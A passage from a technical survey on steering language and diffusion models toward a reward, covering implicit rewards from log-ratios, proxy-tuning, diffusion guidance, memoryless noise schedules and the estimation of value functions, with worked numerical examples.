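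The method in the last row of the table adjusts the network's internal state. A fixed matrix W converts the network's final hidden vector, which typically has a few thousand entries, into one logit per token. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector u_t to the hidden vector at position t, which shifts the logits by W·u_t. They optimise these added vectors for each prompt by sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the vectors to increase the reward.

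They state that such vectors can't in general produce the tilted distribution. One reason is that W·u_t has far fewer degrees of freedom than the vocabulary has tokens. Another is that u_t depends on the position but not on the preceding text. Suppose the reward in the two-token example went to texts that repeat their first token. The second position would then need a shift towards a after a and towards b after b, and a single vector can't provide both.

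The penalty in this method is also an approximation. For small shifts, the KL divergence at one position is about half the variance of the logit shift W·u_t under the base model's next-token probabilities. Entesari and colleagues use this quadratic form in place of the full sequence-level KL divergence, and prove that the two gradients agree to first order when the vectors are small. The approximation may be poor for large interventions. They tested the method on a preference task and a coding task with four models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. It had the highest average best-so-far reward in six of seven model-task combinations. This metric depends only on the best response found, so a sampler can score well on it without matching the tilted distribution.

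### Reading values from a fine-tuned model

When a fine-tuned model already exists, there is a way to get exact values for some reward without training a scorer. Let π be a fine-tuned model that can produce the same texts as the base model p, and define

r_π(y) = β · log( π(y)/p(y) ).

Tilting p by this reward multiplies p(y) by π(y)/p(y), which gives π(y), with Z = 1. The fine-tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for r_π, its implicit reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) stress in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that this holds for any fine-tuned model, including one trained on example answers without a reward.

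The identity extends to unfinished texts. Write π(s) and p(s) for the probabilities that the two models start a text with s. Averaging the implicit weights over the base model's continuations gives

E_p[ π(y)/p(y) | s ] = Σ [ p(y)/p(s) ] · [ π(y)/p(y) ] = π(s)/p(s),

with the sum running over all finished texts that begin with s. So β·log(π(s)/p(s)) is the exact soft value of s for the implicit reward, as Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove. Two ordinary passes through the networks replace a sum over every possible future.

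If training reached the optimum for a known reward r, then π = p* and the log-ratio of a prefix s equals V(s) − V(s₀), which is the value up to a constant. In the two-token example with β = 1, the first token a has a log-ratio of log(0.59/0.8) = log(1.8/2.44) = −0.30. If the second token is b, it adds log(0.5/0.1) = log(9/1.8) = 1.61. The sum is log(9/2.44) = 1.31, which equals the reward for ab minus log Z.

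*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the corresponding result for single tokens. When the reward arrives only at the end, β times a token's log-ratio is V(s·v) − V(s), the change in value from adding the token v to the text s. A token can therefore have a large log-ratio long before any reward arrives. If tokens earn rewards along the way, the token's own reward is added to this difference. One cannot infer from the log-ratios when the reward was earned, because adding Φ(s·v) − Φ(s) to the token rewards, for some function Φ of the text, leaves the optimal model unchanged.

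Yuan and colleagues used the identity to build a scorer for steps in mathematical reasoning. They trained a model on 33,000 problems with eight solutions each, labelling only whether the final answer was correct, and fitted the log-ratio of each complete solution to its label. They read scores for individual steps from the prefix log-ratios. On the MATH benchmark, using these scores to select from 64 samples gave better answers than using a method that labels every step by sampling continuations. That method took about 39 times as much computation for data collection and training. Adding step labels to Yuan and colleagues' training brought no further improvement.

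*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that training fits the log-ratio on whole solutions, while the scorer applies it to prefixes. This objection is compatible with the proof. Prefix log-ratios are exact values for r_π, but r_π assigns a reward to every text the model could write, and training constrains it only near the examples. A prefix value averages exp(r_π/β) over all continuations, so a few unseen continuations with mistakenly high implicit rewards can dominate the average. This is a serious risk with the β of 0.05 that Yuan and colleagues used, because an error of 0.1 in the implicit reward multiplies a continuation's weight by more than seven.

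A good scorer isn't necessarily a good generator either. Of the four training objectives Yuan and colleagues tried, only the one that produced the weakest scorer improved the model's own answers. Log-ratios still have an advantage over separately trained scorers because they always satisfy the averaging property, though possibly for a reward other than the intended one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors are not amplified over the length of the text with values of this kind.

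### Adding a log-ratio to a third model

Because a log-ratio is a correction to logits, a sampler can add it to a model other than the one that developers fine-tuned. Take a small base model, its fine-tuned version, and a large frozen model with the same vocabulary. At each step the sampler uses

ℓ(v) = ℓ_large(v) + ℓ_small tuned(v) − ℓ_small base(v).

Mitchell and colleagues call this emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call it proxy-tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Each token requires one pass through the large model and two through small ones.

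If the "large" model is the small base model, two terms cancel and the result is exactly the tuned model. Otherwise the rule is an approximation, even if the small model's implicit reward is exactly the reward one wants, because the h-function averages over a particular model's continuations and the log-ratio contains the small model's average rather than the large model's. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that they normalise at each token because normalising over whole texts is intractable.

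The error can be large. Suppose the small base model is the two-token model from before and the small tuned model is its tilted version. The third model starts with a or b equally often and ends in b 50% of the time after a, but only 10% of the time after b. For this model, a is the better start because the h-function is 5 after a and 1.8 after b, the reverse of the small model's values. Exact steering would start with a 74% of the time and end in b 79% of the time. The borrowed correction starts with a only 26% of the time and ends in b 61% of the time, which is well above the third model's own 30% but below the 70% from correcting only the last token.

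Real language models agree far more than this about how a text is likely to continue, and the published results are correspondingly better. Liu and colleagues used Llama 2 models, with a 7-billion-parameter pair steering the 70-billion-parameter base model. Averaged over five measures, the steered model closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its own fine-tuned version, but the average hides a wide spread:

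| Test | Small tuned | Large base | Large steered | Large tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following open-ended instructions (win rate, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Arithmetic word problems (%) | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |

The method closes only about half of the gap on the arithmetic problems, and it is similarly limited on code. In one code test, a 7-billion-parameter code model solved 68.9% of the problems by itself. Using it to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model raised the larger model's score to 70.7%, while the directly tuned version of the larger model solved 89.2%. The method works best when fine-tuning mainly teaches a manner of answering, and less well when the large model could have learned more from the training than the small one did.

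Mitchell and colleagues found a similar division when they combined models of different sizes from three families and had GPT-4 judge the answers. A larger base model mostly improved factual accuracy, and a larger fine-tuned pair mostly improved helpfulness. Later work has relaxed the requirement that the models share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) converts models to predict bytes instead of tokens, and uses a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to steer the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) trains the small model with the large model's influence already mixed in. It weights the difference between the large model and the untuned small one at 0.8, and warns that the small model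 may absorb the large one's errors if the weight is too high.

Log-ratios can also be used to adjust the strength of fine-tuning after training. In *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) multiply the log-ratio between a tuned model and its own base model by a number λ. For whole responses, this gives exactly the tilted distribution for a penalty strength of β/λ, because raising exp(r/β) to the power λ gives exp(λr/β). Applied token by token, it is only approximate, because averaging exp(r/β) over possible continuations and then raising the result to the power λ generally differs from averaging exp(λr/β). With λ = 2 in the two-token example, the exact probability that the first token is b is 0.53, while the token-level rule gives 0.66.

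The approximation worked well in their experiments. They retrained summarisation models at penalty strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01 and compared each with the rescaled version of a single model trained at 0.1. The two received similar ratings from an automatic judge over the whole range, including the values that required extrapolation. At extreme settings, the text deteriorated. With λ = 10, a chat model's refusal to explain credit card fraud began to lose its spacing and grammar.

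Running two models doubles the time and memory per token. Liu and colleagues suggest using the rescaled model to find a good penalty strength and then retraining once at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) skips the second round of reward training and trains a single network to reproduce the mixed next-token probabilities, so the network's weights include the steering correction.

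## Diffusion models: the value gradient as a drift, and the condition on the starting noise

A diffusion model moves a noisy image through a continuous space, so the h-function corrects it through a gradient, by adding the drift σ²∇log h derived above, rather than by reweighting a list of next tokens. Users can run the same model with more noise, less noise or none, which changes the size of the correction. The sampler also starts from a random state instead of a fixed prompt, and unless something compensates for that, even an exact h-function gives the wrong output distribution.

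### The stochastic and the deterministic sampler

Many recent image generators use flow matching, which pairs an image X₁ with independent Gaussian noise X₀ and mixes them along a straight line, X_t = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁, as time t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (a finished image). The mixture X_t has density p_t. The network learns the velocity v(x, t), the average of X₁ − X₀ over all lines that pass through x at time t. The sampler starts from random Gaussian noise and follows dX = v dt. Its path is deterministic once the start is drawn, and its state at each time t has the same density p_t.

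A sampler can add noise and keep the same densities if its drift compensates:

dX = [ v + (σ²/2) ∇log p_t ] dt + σ dB.

The gradient ∇log p_t, called the score, points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Noise spreads the samples out, and the score term pulls them back by the same amount. On straight-line paths, v = x/t + ((1 − t)/t)·∇log p_t, so the score can be computed from the velocity without a second network.

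Steering adds σ²∇log h to this drift. If the start is right, which is the subject of the next part, the steered process has density p_t·h/Z at time t, and therefore the score ∇log p_t + ∇log h. To remove the noise without changing the densities, subtract σ²/2 times that score from the steered drift:

v + (σ²/2)∇log p_t + σ²∇log h − (σ²/2)(∇log p_t + ∇log h) = v + (σ²/2)∇log h.

The deterministic sampler thus needs half the correction of the stochastic one. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026) prove both forms in *Are we really tilting?*, and *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* uses the deterministic one. The noise level σ still appears in the deterministic form, even though the sampler adds no noise, because h is an average over the endpoints of a noisy base process.

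### Classifier guidance

When the reward is the log probability of a class and β = 1, h(x, t) is the probability that an image completed from the noisy state x will belong to that class. Steering along the gradient of log h is then classifier guidance, which Uehara and colleagues trace to two papers from 2021. The classifier has to predict the class of the eventual clean image from a noisy one, so using a classifier trained only on clean images is a mistake, like scoring half a sentence as though it were finished.

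A case with two possible "images", +1 and −1, equally likely, shows what the gradient does. For the class +1,

h(x, t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2tx/(1 − t)²)), ∇log h = (2t/(1 − t)²) · (1 − h).

Halfway through sampling, a state at x = −0.5 has a 12% chance of ending at +1 and a gradient of 3.5, while a state at x = +0.5 has an 88% chance and a gradient of 0.5. Guidance therefore weakens as the state becomes more likely to end at +1.

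Practitioners often multiply the classifier gradient by a factor above 1 to get more typical members of a class. The scaled gradient no longer gives an h-transform for a rescaled reward, for the same reason that rescaling a log-ratio token by token was inexact for language models. For example, if every image either belongs to the class or doesn't, each image's class probability is 0 or 1, and raising it to a power changes nothing. The tilted distribution therefore stays the same, but multiplying the gradient still changes the samples.

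People also commonly use the same sampler to condition on a measurement instead of a class. For example, if r(x) is the log probability of an observed blurred photograph given the sharp image x, the sampler draws plausible sharp images.

### What an unweighted start does

The telescoping product behind the h-transform leaves the factor exp(r/β)/h(start), and for a language model h(start) is the constant Z. A diffusion model starts at a random X₀, and h(X₀) varies from one start to another. If the sampler draws X₀ from the usual Gaussian and then applies the exact correction, its finished images have the density

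p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) · E[ 1/h(X₀) | X₁ = x ].

The last factor shouldn't be there. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) calls its effect the initial value function bias. Under the tilted target, starting points that tend to lead to good images should come up more often. An unweighted sampler draws them only as often as the original model does, and can only improve the image each one leads to.

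The bias is easy to compute for Brownian motion with a random start. Let X₁ = X₀ + W₁, where X₀ and W₁ are independent standard normal variables, and let r/β = cx. The base output is N(0, 2), and tilting it gives N(2c, 2). As in the earlier example with a fixed start, ∇log h = c everywhere, so the stochastic sampler adds a constant drift c. Over one unit of time, this drift moves the mean by c, which is half the required shift. The other half must come from reweighting the starting distribution by h(x, 0), which turns N(0, 1) into N(c, 1).

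| Sampler | Starting noise | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic, drift correction c | Reweighted, N(c, 1) | N(2c, 2), the target |
| Deterministic, drift correction c/2 | Reweighted, N(c, 1) | N(2c, 2), the target |
| Stochastic, drift correction c | Unweighted, N(0, 1) | N(c, 2) |
| Deterministic, drift correction c/2 | Unweighted, N(0, 1) | N(0.59c, 2) |

The two samplers produce the same distribution only when they start from the correct noise distribution. From the wrong start, the deterministic sampler does worse because its derivation assumes that the steered densities are p_t·h/Z, which is false here. Its mean m obeys m′ = m/(2(1 + t)) + c/2 and ends at (2 − √2)c. The stochastic sampler's output, N(c, 2), gives a value of the objective J that is 25% below the best possible value, βc².

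Fine-tuning has the same problem. The usual training objective for diffusion models draws X₀ from the original Gaussian and penalises the KL divergence of the path that follows. In the example, its best solution is again the constant drift c. An exactly steered model and a perfectly fine-tuned one would then produce the same distribution, with mean c, but it would not be the tilted distribution. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that if no noise is added after X₀, then X₀ determines X₁, and this kind of fine-tuning has nothing left to change.

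The size of the bias depends on how strongly the starting noise X₀ predicts the output X₁. Let ψ be the squared correlation between them under the base process. In the example ψ is ½, and for a Gaussian output with a linear reward the mean moves by the fraction 1 − ψ of the correct distance. Dandapanthula and Boffi give the corresponding formulas for a quadratic reward, in a derivation that follows the stochastic sampler. If the base output has variance 1 and r/β = −(x − a)², which favours outputs near a, the tilted target moves the mean two thirds of the way to a and shrinks the variance to 0.33. With ψ = 0.5, the steered mean moves half of the way and the variance is 0.38. With ψ = 0.9, the mean moves a sixth of the way and the variance is 0.71.

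One remedy, which Uehara and colleagues recommend, is to draw the starting noise from a density proportional to p₀(x)·h(x, 0). This is correct, but it adds a second sampling problem with as many dimensions as the image, and the proposed solutions train an additional model just to produce that noise.

### The memoryless noise schedule

The alternative is to make h(X₀) constant. If X₀ and X₁ are independent under the base process, the start carries no information about the reward, h(X₀) equals Z for every start, and the unwanted factor becomes a constant. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call such a process memoryless. Within the family of samplers above, all of which have the same densities p_t, they show that the choice of σ decides whether this holds. For straight-line paths their memoryless schedule is

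σ(t) = √( 2(1 − t)/t ).

The noise level σ is infinite at the start and falls to zero at the end. It is about 14 at t = 0.01, 1.4 at the midpoint and 0.14 at t = 0.99. The large early noise erases the starting point before there is an image to damage.

Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain where the formula comes from. Training defines a process that gradually turns an image into noise. Any σ gives a sampler that matches this process's density at each time, but only the formula's σ makes the sampler its exact reversal, with the same joint distribution over whole paths. The noising process ends in noise independent of the original image, so its reversal produces an image independent of the noise the sampler started from.

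Apply this to the example. The base output is again N(0, 2), now reached along straight-line paths from independent standard normal noise. The gradient becomes

∇log h(x, t) = 2ct / ( (1 − t)² + 2t² ).

The value gradient is zero at t = 0, so the starting noise needs no reweighting. The gradient rises to 1.33c at the midpoint and falls to c at the end. The steered process starts from ordinary Gaussian noise, has mean 2ct at time t, and ends with distribution N(2c, 2).

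The schedule has a second advantage, which matters as much in practice. When the sampler is an exact reversal, h(x, t) is the average of exp(r/β) over the clean images that noising could have turned into x. Then p_t·h/Z is exactly the density one would get by taking images from the tilted distribution and noising them in the usual way. The steered model is therefore an ordinary diffusion model for p*, with score ∇log p_t + ∇log h, and one can run it like any other, at whatever noise level s(t) is convenient. The correction to the drift is

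( s²/2 + (1 − t)/t ) · ∇log h.

Setting s to the memoryless level gives the full σ²∇log h, and setting it to zero gives half of that.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that a model fine-tuned to the optimum under the memoryless schedule σ = √(2(1 − t)/t) samples from the tilted distribution at every noise level, including zero, the usual setting for flow models. A developer can therefore fine-tune a model with heavy noise and deploy it without any. Some other schedules, including some with still more noise, are also memoryless and give the right output at the noise level used in training, but the paper proves that only this one lets the user change that level afterwards. In its one-dimensional demonstration, fine-tuning with a constant σ gave visibly biased distributions, while the memoryless schedule recovered the target. The guarantee is for the exact optimum. A half-trained network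 need not correspond to the score of any noised distribution, and its outputs may then depend on the noise level.

### Work that departs from the schedule

Dandapanthula and Boffi report that practitioners often use a milder schedule because infinite noise at t = 0 is awkward to simulate. They prove, for Gaussian outputs with a quadratic reward, that no schedule recovers the tilted distribution if it leaves the output correlated with the starting noise. Simulating images and then working back through them takes up much of the training time, so *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (2026) reduces this computation by redesigning the base process to have a linear drift while keeping it memoryless.

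Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, remove the noise. They fine-tune the deterministic sampler directly and penalize the size of its change in velocity. They report much faster convergence and acknowledge that the result is not exactly the tilted distribution. The discrepancy is more than a small bias, because without noise each state has only one outcome, so the h-function has nothing to average over and the control penalty is no longer a KL divergence. There is then no formula for the distribution the trained model should produce. The paper's most striking speedup, from 345 to 32 seconds per update on a 4-billion-parameter image model, comes from a separate shortcut, computing the training signal only for the last few denoising steps. Beyler and Bach object that training on the late steps can alter the model's behaviour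 at the early ones, because one network serves all the steps.

Beyler and Bach keep the memoryless schedule but deliberately depart from the tilted distribution. They object that tilting shifts probability between distant kinds of output when the user only wanted to improve outputs within each kind. Suppose half of a model's outputs come from a narrow cluster and half from a wide one, and the reward favours points near a line through both centres. Tilting favours the narrow cluster because its points already tend to lie closer to the line. With cluster variances of 0.25 and 0.5 and β = 0.1, the narrow cluster's share rises from 50% to 57%.

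Diffusion models determine coarse features, such as which digit an image shows, before fine ones. The proposed method therefore penalizes control more heavily early in generation than late. In a test on handwritten digits with brightness as the reward, ordinary Adjoint Matching reached an average brightness of 0.176, with 18.0% zeros and 3.4% ones. The weighted version reached 0.180, with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones.

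On the two clusters, making the penalty 100,000 times higher until t = 0.5 or later raised the reward without disturbing the balance between them. Returning the penalty to normal at t = 0.25 gave nearly the same result as never raising it, because the clusters had not yet separated.

When the penalty on control varies over time, h is no longer a plain average over the base model's outputs. The substitution V = β·log h made the control equation linear only because the penalty was constant in time, and with a varying penalty an extra term remains. One limiting case is still simple. If the penalty is prohibitively large until some time t* and normal afterwards, the optimal sampler follows the base model up to t* and applies the exact h-transform from there. Its output density is p(x)·exp(r(x)/β)·E[1/h(X_{t*}, t*) | X₁ = x]. This is the initial-value bias again, moved to a later time, and here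 it is useful because the sampler improves each half-formed image without changing the mix of half-formed images. Someone steering a frozen model can get the same effect by switching the guidance on at t*.

### Discrete diffusion

Some diffusion models generate sequences of symbols, such as DNA or text. The common kind, masked diffusion, starts with every position hidden behind a mask and reveals positions in random order until none is left. In continuous time it is a jump process, described by the rate Q(x → y) at which it moves from the partial sequence x to another one, y. In a short time dt it makes that jump with probability Q(x → y)dt, and multiplying by the usual ratio gives the steered rate

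Q*(x → y) = Q(x → y) · h(y, t)/h(x, t).

Uehara and colleagues present this as the discrete counterpart of the drift correction. Suppose the second position is revealed first in the two-token example from the language-model case. The base model makes it b with probability 0.18, and the ratio raises this to 0.18 · 9/2.44 = 0.66. The reward is then fixed, so the first position follows the base model, which makes it a with probability 0.08/0.18 = 0.44. The text ab therefore has probability 0.295, the same as when the model wrote from left to right.

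When the steps are small enough, only one position changes at a time. A DNA sequence of 200 positions has at most 800 possible next states, and a sampler could in principle evaluate h for all of them. Another method needs less computation. It treats the symbols as points in a continuous space and extrapolates from a single gradient of the value function. Uehara and colleagues caution that this has no formal guarantee, because the symbols are discrete and there are no intermediate values over which to define a derivative.

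Practical samplers reveal several positions per step, and the number of possible token combinations grows exponentially with the number of positions. *D-DOIT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if each multi-position transition of the frozen model is multiplied by the ratio of h-values, the finished sequences follow the tilted distribution exactly. The base distribution in the theorem is whatever the frozen sampler produces with its chosen number of steps, including its errors, so coarse steps do not weaken the result. There is also no initial-value bias, because every sequence starts from the same fully masked state, where h equals Z.

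The program they run is a different object from the one in the theorem. At each step it draws a limited number of candidate next states, M, from the frozen model. It fills in the remaining masks of each candidate in one go, scores the completed sequence, and picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to the exponentiated reward. More candidates bring it closer to reweighting the full set of transitions, but other errors remain however large M becomes:

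- The one-go completion fills each masked position independently, so it ignores how the missing symbols depend on one another and estimates the wrong average.
- The sampler can flatten the model's probabilities to get more varied candidates, and omits the factor that would undo this.
- An optional last stage copies a partial sequence K times, finishes every copy and keeps the best, which changes the output distribution in the way best-of-N does.

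Wu and colleagues state that the exact guarantee does not hold for the practical sampler, but the sampler does find high rewards. On a benchmark of 200-letter DNA sequences meant to activate genes in liver cells, steering raised the frozen model's median predicted activity from 0.17 to 6.19, compared with 5.61 for DRAKES, a version of the model fine-tuned with a KL penalty. The steered sampler used about 54,000 network evaluations per sequence, while the frozen model needs 128 without steering. On a second DNA task, drawing 708 sequences from the frozen model and keeping the best took about as long as steering and captured much of the gain.

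## How the value function is estimated, and why it is hard to compute

Steering requires the h-function at every state the sampler visits, and h is an average over everything the base model might still produce. One can add up the endings by hand for a two-token text, but adding up every ending is impossible for a long text or an image, so practical samplers estimate h. Some methods train a network in advance, others sample completions during generation, and those that use the least compute skip the averaging.

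| Estimator | Work before steering | Work at each steered step | Error left with unlimited samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on finished outputs | Sample outputs, train a network | One pass of that network | Whatever the network cannot fit |
| Bellman regression | Train a network on neighbouring states | One pass of that network | The same, plus errors copied from later states |
| Average over K completions | None | K full completions | None |
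| Reward of one predicted output | None | One prediction and one reward | The error from scoring the average output instead of each possible output |
| One-step posterior sampler | Train a sampler once for all rewards | K passes of that sampler | Errors in the trained sampler |

### The Jensen gap

Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The exponential is convex, so if R is the reward of a random completion of s,

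E[exp(R/β) | s] ≥ exp(E[R | s]/β), and therefore V(s) ≥ E[R | s].

The two sides are equal only if every completion earns the same reward. When the rewards vary little, the gap is about Var(R)/(2β), so it widens as β falls.

As in the two-token example, an estimator that averages plain rewards undervalues states with uncertain outcomes. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their average rewards are the same, but with β = 0.1 their soft values are 0.50 and 0.93, so exact steering multiplies the uncertain prefix's probability by a factor 74 times larger.

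In *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) draw M candidate next states from a frozen diffusion model, estimate the value V of each, and pick one with probability proportional to exp(V/β). The trained version of their estimator, SVDD-MC, predicts the expected reward instead of the soft value. They suggest using 5 to 20 candidates per step. In practice, they often set β to zero in the selection rule, which means always picking the candidate with the highest estimated value. This raises rewards, but the method then no longer targets the tilted distribution.

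### How many completions a rare reward requires

The most direct estimate of h(s), the plug-in estimate, averages the weights of K rollouts, which are completions that the base model samples from s:

ĥ(s) = (1/K) Σ exp(r(y_k)/β).

The average of w = exp(r/β) over K sampled completions is an unbiased estimate of h, the expected value of w. Its typical relative error is √(Var(w)/K)/h. Suppose that one completion in 1,000 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Then h = 0.999 + 0.001·exp(1/β), while the average reward is 0.001 for any β.

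| β | h | Soft value V | Rollouts for a typical error of 10% in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.002 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.006 | 0.003 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 1.147 | 0.028 | 1,650 |
| 0.1 | 23.0 | 0.314 | 91,400 |
| 0.05 | 485,166 | 0.655 | 99,900 |

When β is large, the rare success barely affects h, so an estimate that misses it is still close. As β becomes small, almost all of h comes from the successes, and the sample has to include about a hundred of them. The number of rollouts needed levels off near 100,000 because this reward has only two levels. If rewards instead follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1, h depends on ever higher and rarer rewards as β falls, and the number needed is 100·(exp(1/β²) − 1). That is 172 rollouts at β = 1, about 5,400 at β = 0.5 and about 890 million at β = 0.25.

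When K is small, an unbiased estimate of h can still be far off. With β = 0.1 and K = 10 rollouts, the sampler finds no success 99% of the time and estimates h as 1 instead of 23. In nearly all other cases it finds exactly one success and estimates h as about 2,200. The estimate of h is correct on average, but its logarithm is too low on average, again by Jensen's inequality. The expected estimate of V is 0.008, while the true value is 0.314.

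### Training a network to predict the value

Regression moves the averaging into training. As in FUDGE, one labels each partial output s with the result it led to, here the weight w of the finished output, and trains a network h_θ to minimise the squared error. The expected loss splits in two:

E[(h_θ(s) − w)²] = E[(h_θ(s) − h(s))²] + E[Var(w | s)].

The last term does not depend on θ, so the best possible network is h itself. Rohatgi and colleagues describe this as a popular approach for language models and note that limited data, imperfect optimisation and a network that is not flexible enough all leave errors. For diffusion models, Chang and colleagues take a clean output, add the usual training noise and label the result with the clean output's weight. This avoids simulating the denoising process, and one reward evaluation provides training examples at every noise level.

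Rare rewards also make training difficult. In the example with β = 0.1, the labels are either 1 or 22,026, and only one in a thousand outputs has the larger label. The training loss also averages errors over states that the base model visits, whereas steering moves the sampler toward other states. In Chang and colleagues' error bound, this mismatch can multiply the effect of the guidance error by the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest, which is also 22,026 in this example.

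Bellman regression needs no finished output for each training target. It uses the soft Bellman equation, drawing next states s′ₖ from the base model and fitting V(s) to

β · log( (1/K) Σ exp( V̂(s′ₖ)/β ) ),

where V̂ is the current estimate and equals the true reward at finished outputs. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) presents this method as soft Q-learning. A language model can replace the sample average with an exact sum over its vocabulary. Looking one step ahead makes the targets less noisy, but it copies errors at later states into the targets for earlier ones. A sampled average also makes the logarithm too low on average, as before. One can remove this bias by fitting h instead of V, but then the targets span the same enormous range as the weights.

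### Scoring a predicted output, or sampling one in a single pass

Diffusion models have a shortcut for estimating value that language models lack. At any noisy state x, the network can predict the average clean output, x̂ = E[X₁ | X_t = x]. The reward of that prediction approximates the value, V(x) ≈ r(x̂), without rollouts or training. SVDD-PM, the training-free version of Li and colleagues' method, uses this estimate.

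The average of several plausible outputs may not itself be plausible. Suppose the earlier model, with two equally likely "images" at +1 and −1, has reward r(x) = x² and β = 1. Every finished output has reward 1, so V is constant and the correct guidance is zero everywhere. Halfway through sampling, the predicted clean output is tanh(2x). The shortcut evaluates the reward at this prediction, so at x = 0 it gives a value of 0 instead of 1. At x = 0.5 it gives a gradient of 1.28, although the correct gradient is zero. More samples cannot fix this, because the shortcut never evaluates the reward of individual outcomes.

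The shortcut can also give the right guidance when its value is wrong. For Brownian motion with a linear reward, log h was cx + c²(1 − t)/2, while scoring the average endpoint gives cx. The missing term does not depend on x, because the spread of outcomes is the same at every x, so the gradient is still c. Where the spread changes with x, as it does for the two images, the shortcut gives the wrong gradient too.

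*Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* keeps the individual outcomes but avoids simulating each one. Potaptchik, Saravanan and colleagues train a network Φ(ε; t, x) that turns fresh noise ε into a random clean output consistent with the noisy state x, in a single pass. Ordinary one-step generators map each x to a single endpoint and so cannot represent this variety. With K noise draws, the estimate of the value is

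V̂(x, t) = β · log( (1/K) Σ exp( r(Φ(εₖ; t, x))/β ) ).

If the reward is differentiable, one can differentiate this formula directly. Otherwise there is an expression that only needs reward values. Under the memoryless schedule with straight-line paths it is

∇log h(x, t) = ( t/(1 − t)² ) · ( E_w[X₁ | x] − E[X₁ | x] ),

where E_w weights each possible clean output by exp(r/β). The guidance points from the average output towards the reward-weighted average output. For the two images and the class +1, the weighted average is 1 and the plain average is 2h − 1, which recovers the classifier-guidance formula given earlier.

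Training this sampler takes substantial work, but it only has to be done once because the same sampler works for every later reward. Each posterior sample then takes much less compute to draw, but the number required does not fall. If one completion in 1,000 earns the reward, so does one posterior sample in 1,000.

### Why a good fit to h can give bad guidance

A language-model sampler compares values of h between tokens, but a diffusion sampler uses the gradient ∇log h = ∇h/h. A regression can fit h closely and still get its gradient wrong. Chang and colleagues illustrate this with the functions sin(nx)/n, which approach zero everywhere as n grows, while their slopes continue to oscillate between −1 and 1.

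Suppose the true h is 1 everywhere, so no guidance is needed, and a network learns ĥ(x) = 1 + sin(100x)/100. Its error never exceeds 1%, but the resulting guidance swings between about −1 and 1 over distances of about 0.03. Because the guidance is ∇h divided by h, the same error in ∇h produces a larger error in the guidance where h is small.

Their remedy, variationally stable Doob's matching, adds a penalty on steep slopes to the regression:

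minimise E[(h_θ(X_t) − w)²] + λ · E[|∇h_θ(X_t)|²].

Computing the penalty requires the gradient of the network but not of the reward. For fixed λ, when the penalised loss is close to its minimum, the network is close to the function that minimises it, and their gradients are close too. That function is not quite h, because the penalty flattens real slopes as well as spurious ones. For example, if X_t is a standard normal variable, the penalty divides the degree-k Hermite component of h by 1 + kλ, so it suppresses rapid oscillations more than broad trends. In general, the penalty introduces a squared error at most proportional to λ² in h and to λ in its gradient. If λ is too small, the gradient remains unstable, but increasing λ too far weakens the guidance.

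Chang and colleagues prove that with n training samples in d dimensions and λ = n^(−2/(d+8)), the expected squared error of the guidance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−2/(d+8)), up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the outputs lie in a bounded region and the weights lie between two positive constants. Halving this bound takes about 32 times as many samples in two dimensions and about 2⁵⁴ times as many in 100 dimensions, so the theorem gives no useful sample count for raw images. If the data lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, the rate depends on the subspace's dimension instead. The constant in the bound grows without limit as the noise level falls to zero, so the sampler stops slightly early.

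### Estimating the gradient from random first steps

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, estimate the gradient without training anything. Their method, DOIT, starts M rollouts from the current state x and records the first state x′ₘ and the final output yₘ of each. It then computes

∇ĥ(x) = (1/M) Σ exp(r(yₘ)/β) · ∇ₓ log p(x′ₘ | x),

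and divides by ĥ(x), the average weight of the same rollouts. Each base step is a Gaussian, so the gradient on the right has a simple formula. For a short step, it is proportional to the random noise in that step. DOIT thus averages the random first moves, gives more weight to those that led to high rewards, and pushes the sampler in the resulting direction. It never differentiates the reward, which can come from a physics simulation or any other program.

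The ratio becomes unstable when few rollouts succeed, so DOIT replaces the denominator ĥ with a small floor η whenever ĥ falls below η. Zhu and colleagues prove that with M rollouts and η = M^(−1/6), the squared error of the guidance is at most order M^(−1/6), up to logarithmic factors. The rate does not depend on the dimension, but halving the bound takes about 64 times as many rollouts. Their proof assumes that the base model reaches the desired outputs with at least some fixed probability, and they acknowledge that extremely rare rewards make the estimate unreliable.

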